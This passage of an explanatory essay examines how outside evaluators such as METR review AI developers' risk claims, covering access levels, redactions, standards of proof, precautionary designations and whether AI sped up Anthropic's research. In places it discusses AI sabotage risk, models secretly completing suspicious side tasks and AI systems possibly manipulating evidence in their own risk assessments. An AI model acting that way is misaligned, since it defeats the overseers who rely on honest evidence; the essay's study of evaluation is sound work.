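The public can't read either company's answers, so a reader who accepts METR's conclusion about GPT-5 is also accepting OpenAI's answers without seeing them. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had removed details of the checklist from the GPT-5 report, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions, and he thought OpenAI's review of the text was reasonable because METR had not meant the report as formal oversight.

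Later evaluations used the same approach. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because its architecture and training incentives had not changed in ways that mattered to the risk. Outside testing can hardly establish such facts about a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to a questionnaire, and its communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published. A wrong answer from OpenAI about one model would also affect METR's judgment of the next if METR relied on it again.

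### Reviewing the method for gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone could download and retrain it. OpenAI first retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments' method but did not test the model. It worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini.

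OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations on drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests. The recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Even so, the review improved the evidence. OpenAI's o3, already close to the High threshold, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests laboratory procedures, so an error in that test could have changed the verdict. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version and added training data that resembled the test more closely.

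METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine, but METR counted eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not tell readers what result would have changed the verdict, even though it had confidential access.

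OpenAI also asked METR to remove a passage that mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The company considers its drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers can't tell what the differences were.

The review is good evidence that OpenAI tried harder to bring out the model's dangerous abilities than it would have alone. It is much weaker evidence that the model was below the High threshold, because METR never measured that.

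### Reviewing Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic argues in its sabotage risk reports that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. The argument depends partly on limits to what the models can do, though the reports do not concern a single threshold. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted text of the October 2025 report, which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also saw a critique by an internal Anthropic team and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

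One of METR's follow-up questions uncovered a mistake that a reader of the public report could not have discovered. In its checklist answers, Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict Anthropic. One interview is very weak evidence that the answers were accurate. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false, a randomly chosen interviewee would not know 90% of the time, and none of ten interviewees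 would know about 35% of the time.

METR assessed how extensive the redactions were, whether Anthropic gave good public reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found only two kinds of redacted information material to its assessment: the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4, which METR could not verify directly, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's public version describes what the company had shared on these points, so readers know which parts of the conclusion depend on information they can't see.

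The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and covers five redacted passages. METR thought publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic without helping the public much, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

The confidential material included redacted passages and Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on secretly completing suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. What METR learned about training also made it doubt that the behaviour of the previous model, Opus 4.5, was strong evidence about Opus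 4.6.

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, it objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's autonomy was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

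METR also said its confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A judge who relies on METR's conclusion and also counts the absence of incidents as separate evidence would be counting it twice.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends its review of the version it first received. That review is also better for judging how carefully Anthropic reasons without outside help. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, which matter for the worked case.

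### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Reviewers can have very different access and still describe their work as independent evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Basic assurance, suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model |
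| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | More targeted tests, suitable for a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate assessment, suitable when a decision to deploy depends on it |

The access level matters most when the verdict is "not crossed". An evaluator with AL1 access can report that it found no sign of a dangerous ability. With AL3 access, it can also retrain the model to check whether someone who stole the weights could bring out that ability. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been black-box by this definition, even though it included the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions.

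Time also limits what evaluators can check. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is little time to notice that a test has failed for a trivial reason, fix it and run it again.

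*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them, so their conclusion holds only if that information is right, and it mainly concerns a particular system. AAL-2 requires more confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk, so it could support a conclusion about the company as well as one model. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

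Good access therefore doesn't guarantee high assurance. A reviewer who has seen every internal detail of a model might still not know that the company has another, more capable version. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state when their findings expire, since a change to the model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows.

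### Checking the terms of a review

A reviewer can be right about everything it examined and never have had the chance to examine the weakest part of the case. The terms of the three METR reviews, as METR describes them, show what to look for:

| Question | gpt-oss, 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Opus 4.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope? | OpenAI | Anthropic wrote the argument, and METR chose its follow-up questions | Same as for Opus 4 |
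| Who could change METR's text? | OpenAI, which asked for one material edit | Anthropic, which made no changes | Anthropic; METR reworded one minor point |
| Could METR say whether redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long did it take? | Not stated | About ten weeks | Three weeks |
| Could METR publish disagreements? | Yes, after OpenAI's approval | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic could veto the whole review |

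Even honest reviews can mislead if the developer can veto their publication. If it blocked every unfavourable review, all the published ones would be favourable, whatever its models were like. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR said it wanted to limit developers to redacting sensitive information in future.

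A developer gives up little by letting reviewers say whether redactions mattered, and the statement is very useful to readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. If reviewers usually include such a statement, readers who find it missing from a review have reason to ask whether the developer prevented it.

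Evaluators take different approaches to payment. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does take free access to models from developers, which it also uses in its other research. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the developer, but a developer that dislikes a harsh review can still invite someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

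### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on working with outside auditors or evaluators.

Negotiations over publication were difficult. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR proposed its own rules on 14 October. Under these rules, developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and should let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. METR also promises to describe the scope and limitations of its work,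 and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it can't remove.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information.

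These terms are much better than those of the Opus 4.6 review, but METR must take some things on trust. NDTV reports that METR still cannot examine the model's architecture. The checklist item on hidden computation between visible words is partly a question about architecture, so METR may have to rely on what Anthropic tells it about that item.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from SecureBio would therefore deserve less weight than an equally favourable one from METR, even if SecureBio knew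 more about biology.

Anthropic also chose Accenture and will pay directly for its work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful technical work, but it has more to lose than METR does from a report that damages Anthropic.

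Developers have real reasons to limit reviewers' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, they stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify secure offices and limits on copying data, but not letting developers veto reviewers' conclusions.

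On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step towards that access.

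## Choosing the standard of proof

Reviewers with good access can reduce uncertainty but rarely remove it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The standard of proof determines whether a plausible crossing is enough to act on.

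The probability that a model has crossed a threshold is different from the probability that should trigger action, though the two are easy to confuse. Evidence about the model determines how likely a crossing is. The probability required for action depends on how much harm would result from missing a real crossing or acting on a false one, and tests of the model can measure only part of that harm. Whoever assesses the evidence also has to know which side bears the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

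### Calculating when to act

Let p be the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing. Both costs measure how much worse things turn out than if the judge had been right. A judge who treats the threshold as crossed has a 1 − p chance of raising a false alarm, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. A judge who treats it as not crossed has an expected cost of p × M. It is better to treat the threshold as crossed when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

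p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad, F:M is 1:1 and the judge should act when p, the probability of a crossing, is above 0.50. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should act when p is above 1/20, or 0.05.

In the earlier invented example, a developer's denial left a 0.15 probability that its model had crossed the threshold. If a missed crossing is as bad as a false alarm (1:1), restricting the model has an expected loss of 0.85 and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.15, so the judge should leave it alone. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad (1:19), the expected loss from leaving the model alone rises to 0.15 × 19, or 2.85, so the judge should restrict it. The two options are equal when a missed crossing is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as a false alarm. Judges may be able to agree on whether a pandemic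 or a failed power grid would be more than six times as bad as a delayed product, even though nobody can quantify those harms exactly.

Because the public bears most of the harm from a missed crossing, a developer may give that harm too little weight. Suppose the true ratio is 1:19 but the developer counts only a tenth of the harm to the public. It will then use a ratio of 1:1.9 and wait until p reaches about 0.34. At 0.15, it would do nothing, even if it had estimated the probability honestly. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the standard.

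The standard of proof should also depend on what the judge would do in response. Suppose unnecessary extra logging does 1 unit of harm and failing to log when needed does 19, while an unnecessary halt to development does 40 and failing to halt when needed does 60. The judge should add logging when the probability of a crossing is above 5%, but halt development only when it is above 40%. At 15%, the judge should add logging without halting. A policy with only one response to a crossing doesn't allow a milder response at a lower probability. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. A company that expects a crossing to stop its work will naturally want a lot of proof.

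Developers can reduce this problem by preparing before they reach the threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning alert for cyberattack capability. Google thought a revision within the next few months could reach the actual threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards. The paper recommends building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for uncertainty.

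### Legal standards and "cannot rule out"

Courts use different standards of proof for different kinds of mistake. Most civil cases require a balance of probabilities, meaning the claim is more likely true than false. This suits a dispute over money, where wrongly making one side pay is about as bad as wrongly letting it off. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because most people think it far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91, for the probability of guilt.

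American courts also have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence". In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. The court thought the ordinary civil standard protected patients too little, but it doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was ill and likely to be dangerous. AI thresholds raise a similar problem, since a standard that no available test could meet would lead to the same verdict on every system, whatever the evidence.

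Courts attach no official numbers to the two higher standards, and developers attach none to "cannot rule out", so some of these figures are rough:

| Standard | Probability of a crossing required | F:M that would justify it | Verdict at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | 19:1 | Not crossed |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | 3:1 | Not crossed |
| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | 1:1 | Not crossed |
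| Cannot rule out | Perhaps 5% | 1:19 | Crossed |

For most danger thresholds, a missed crossing is worse than a false alarm, so a judge should usually act even when the probability of a crossing is well below 50%. All three legal standards would be too demanding for these thresholds, but they make more sense for maturity levels. If a declaration of AGI would permanently end a partner's right to a technology worth billions, for example, the partner could reasonably insist on clear and convincing evidence.

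### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer whose systems cross a threshold make a "strong argument" that those systems are safe. For biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard is about the danger that remains after safeguards, so a model could be well over the threshold and still meet it.

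The argument has to be stronger when the danger is greater. If sabotage by an AI system is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument may be enough, and it can rely on the system's limited abilities. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards", because the systems might have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it if the case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He argues that a company that badly wanted to proceed could always convince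 itself.

Anthropic concedes part of this, saying in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate. Until they do, outsiders can criticise a particular argument but can't tell how strong it had to be.

The policy's acceleration threshold mixes two standards of proof. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, but it need only be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. Suppose a judge thinks a doubling is 60% likely and that, if it happened, there is a 30% chance automation was a substantial cause. The probability of both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, so the judge would reject the claim if the whole of it had to be more likely than not. But under the policy's wording, the judge could find that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because a doubling is expected and a 30% chance is surely plausible.

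### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof matters most when the standard is demanding. If the probability of a crossing is 15%, a regulator could not show that a crossing was more likely than not. Moving the burden to the developer under the same standard would change nothing, because the developer could show that its model had probably stayed below the threshold (85%). But if the developer had to show that the model was at least 95% likely to be below the threshold, it would fail. That rule is equivalent to acting whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%.

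The burden also determines who has to produce evidence. In the same example, the probability of a crossing was 30% before anyone said anything. To lower it to 5%, the developer would need evidence about eight times as probable if the model had not crossed as if it had. Its denial was only 2.4 times as probable, so it would have to add much stronger evidence, such as tests by an outsider. It makes sense to put this burden on the developer because it has the model and can run the tests far more cheaply than anyone else.

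Anthropic's policies have placed the burden of proof differently over time. From October 2024, the company could use its ordinary safeguards for a model only if it made an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far away" from its capability thresholds. Other models needed ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse, so a lack of evidence led to more protection.

By contrast, one of the current policy's promises to delay development applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. If nobody can tell how close the competitors are, the promise doesn't apply.

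The European Union's AI Act shifts the burden of proof by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

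A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so its provider would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission would not have to show that the model had any particular capability.

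The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply. The presumption doesn't arise below 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can still designate a model it considers equally capable. The Act therefore uses the number of operations, which is fairly easy to calculate, to decide who must make the case.

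Training compute would be a poor basis for a final verdict because a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less compute. Some experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues warned that developers could game compute thresholds or that the thresholds would soon become ineffective. The experts disagreed about what role the thresholds should play, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. The EU's presumption is consistent with that view, since it triggers scrutiny and duties and the provider can contest it.

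Amodei's proposal for American legislation would go further. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and regulators could block training or deployment if they deemed the risks unacceptable. Such a law would still need to specify whether the regulator must show the risks are unacceptable or the company must show they are acceptable. That choice would decide the outcome in the "ambiguous" cases discussed below.

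### Three precautionary designations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards before concluding that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. Two of the three cases, both from 2025, concern helping people with only basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The third, Astra, concerns hacking.

| System and date | Developer's position | Evidence the developer cited |
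|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Anthropic could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3, and had not determined that the model had crossed | Improving knowledge of weapons-related subjects, and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and an assessment by SecureBio |
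| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | Recent internal tests and expert assessments, without scores |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI judged that the model was Critical | Published test results, including attacks on recent vulnerabilities and expert work on hardened software |

Outsiders learned the most from the evidence for Opus 4 and for Astra's later designation. In Anthropic's trial, participants' plans scored about 63% with Opus 4 and about 25% with only the internet. That difference is large, but a good plan is still far from a working weapon. The trial is therefore a good reason for precaution but much weaker evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

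With OpenAI's August statement about Astra, outsiders had little to go on except the company's willingness to make a costly admission.

A precautionary designation shows only that the developer thought the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was high enough to act on. If the developer acts whenever it puts that chance at 5% or more, its actual estimate could be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%. A headline that Opus 4 "can help build weapons" would therefore have greatly overstated what Anthropic claimed.

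The designations also had different consequences. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 protections and released Opus 4 on the day it announced them, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for a High model. A false alarm in either case would have done fairly little harm, which justifies acting on a low probability. Critical status affects development itself, so a false alarm about Astra would have done OpenAI more harm. This may be one reason OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite verdict within 25 days.

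### Whether anything can be ruled out

Critics can reasonably object that no set of tests proves a model lacks an ability. If "cannot rule out" means the probability is above zero, every model would count as having crossed every threshold, and the phrase would be useless.

Anthropic used the phrase more selectively than that in May 2025. On the day it released Opus 4, it ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that raised planners' scores by a factor of about 1.7 in the same trial. It also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level of protection, for Opus 4. The company must have treated some small probability as low enough to ignore, though it didn't publish a number.

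The phrase applies to more models as they get better at the tests. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks when it explained version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risks were low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risks were high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

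Something similar happened with the automation of AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in its policy, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The assessments had also become more subjective than the company wanted. It therefore published the sabotage report discussed earlier, which was much like the analysis its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the report was useful whether or not the model had crossed.

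The best answer to the objection is to replace "cannot rule out" with a number. A developer could promise to act if its assessors put the probability of a crossing above 5%. The number would be subjective, but outsiders could challenge it and compare it with the developer's view of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Acting without finding out

Precaution can also let a company avoid finding out how dangerous its model is, because once it has applied the safeguards, it may see little reason to pay for a study that might settle the question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it again treated the model as High in biology as a precaution and again said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

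Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4 required a follow-up assessment after the company applied ASL-3, to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards. The policy did not require Anthropic to establish whether the model had crossed the original threshold.

Knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold matters even if the answer wouldn't change that model's safeguards. Other developers may have similar models without the same protections, and regulators may want to know whether they need to act. A firm result would also give the developer a better starting point for judging its next model. If the model turned out not to have crossed the threshold, researchers who had lost access to legitimate help could get it back.

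Developers should be allowed to take precautions before a study is complete, since the danger might arrive first, but each precautionary designation should come with a plan. The developer would name the test that could settle the question, set a date for the result, and explain publicly if it missed the date. If a newer model had replaced the old one by then, the developer could test the newer one instead.

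### Moving the threshold

Developers often rewrite a threshold when their models get close to it, which can look like an attempt to avoid crossing it. Anthropic has given some grounds for this suspicion. In October 2024, it replaced its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently with a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests but not automatically to stronger safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

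Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It had decided that the copying abilities it originally described didn't justify ASL-3. It also thought that attackers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model with an employee's help. These may be good reasons, but an outsider can't tell whether the company would have found them as persuasive if its models had been further from the threshold.

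In 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July. The April version clarified that AI must double the pace of progress in overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. The July version excluded cases where AI only keeps progress at its usual pace, even if that pace would have halved without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not strong evidence of that.

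Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions have become more detailed. More detail usually makes a threshold easier to judge, but both clarifications also made this one harder to cross. However, Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrote the threshold only to stay below it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on expected future models.

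Judges can protect themselves by applying both the old and new wording to the same evidence. If the verdict is the same, the change doesn't matter for that model. If only the new wording clears the model, judges should report both verdicts and examine the developer's reason for the change. A stricter rule would apply new wording only to models the developer has not yet tested.

### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

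A verdict should include both the likelihood that the system has crossed the threshold and the quality of the evidence for that estimate. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analysis at American intelligence agencies, treats these separately. It assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very unlikely" (5% to 20%), "unlikely" (20% to 45%) and "likely" (55% to 80%). Analysts' confidence in a judgment depends on things like the quality of their sources and the gaps in them. The directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

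Words such as "unlikely" can mislead readers who don't know what range of probabilities a developer has in mind. Anthropic grades some claims in its August risk report as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". On the American scale, which doesn't include "somewhat unlikely", something "very unlikely" could have a probability of 15%. That would be high enough to act on if a missed crossing were 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

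Confidence matters because it indicates how much another test might change the estimate. Suppose two judges each put the probability of a crossing at 15% and would act above 30%. One has good evidence and expects a further test to move the estimate to either 12% or 18%, so the test could not change the decision. The other has only a brief statement from the developer, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the test would raise the estimate to 54% and a three in four chance that it would lower it to 2%. The average is still 15%, but the second judge has a much better reason to ask for the test before deciding.

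Anthropic's August risk report also commented on its confidence. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the company judged that it had not yet met the acceleration threshold but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. That was a useful warning, but a reader still needed a probability to compare with the point at which to act. A fuller verdict on the invented model might read:

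The model is very unlikely (about 15%) to have crossed the threshold. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends on the developer's account of a single round of tests. A test by an outside group, with the model's refusals removed, could change it substantially.

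## A worked case: whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In November, it declared it had met the threshold. Outsiders couldn't test either verdict and had to rely on Anthropic's risk reports, system cards and share prospectus, and on the findings of METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal records.

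### What the threshold requires

Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities and it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. To meet the first condition, the company's models would have to gain in one year what they used to gain in two. A judge still has to settle several questions before looking at the evidence.

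One question is how long the faster pace must last. A strict judge would wait for a full year at double speed, while a less strict one would accept several months at that speed if nothing suggested that progress was about to slow.

Another question is what to compare the pace with. Since the July revision, the comparison has been with the company's own past pace, not with how fast it would progress without AI. The judge still has to choose which past years to use, and choosing an unusually slow period would make later progress look faster.

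The judge also needs a measure of capability. Anthropic's capability index is the obvious choice, but the policy concerns capabilities overall, while most of the index's benchmarks have answers that are easy to check. Finally, "substantial cause" could mean that AI produced a third of the increase or nearly all of it.

It helps to split the threshold into two claims:

In the observed version of the claim, Anthropic's models have improved at least twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI has plausibly been a substantial cause. In the expected version, Anthropic has good reason to think its models will soon improve at that pace, with AI plausibly a substantial cause.

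Either claim would be enough, but they need different evidence.

### From February to July

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of its answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

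Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. This mattered more because the survey was small, which METR had already criticised. Readers of the public report were unlikely to notice the mistake because Anthropic had only summarised the results. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on unpublished tests of AI research and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

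METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Since the model was widely available and many users would have wanted to announce it, the lack of such reports is fairly good evidence about automation, but very weak evidence about the pace of research inside Anthropic, which the public couldn't see. METR also complained that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

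That possibility soon became the main question. In the spring, Anthropic said it took seriously a figure of 4x for the productivity gain its staff got from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what this would mean. On one straightforward interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

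Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a figure that did not depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. However, he assumed that code was as good and as concise as before, which may be false if AI writes longer code. Others at METR disagreed with him. Claude had checked his mathematics, but no person besides Kwa had.

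Even if correct, neither figure would show that the threshold had been crossed, because the policy requires models to improve twice as fast, and doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count. But by July, anyone judging the case had good reason to suspect that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Staff reported large gains, code output had risen sharply, and the company's index had climbed unusually fast up to Mythos Preview.

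### What the August report left out

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covers February to July and rates the risk from automated research as low. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found noticeably less conviction in this rating than before, partly because Anthropic's models had saturated its best tests of research tasks, so the tests could no longer measure how much better a new model was. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products.

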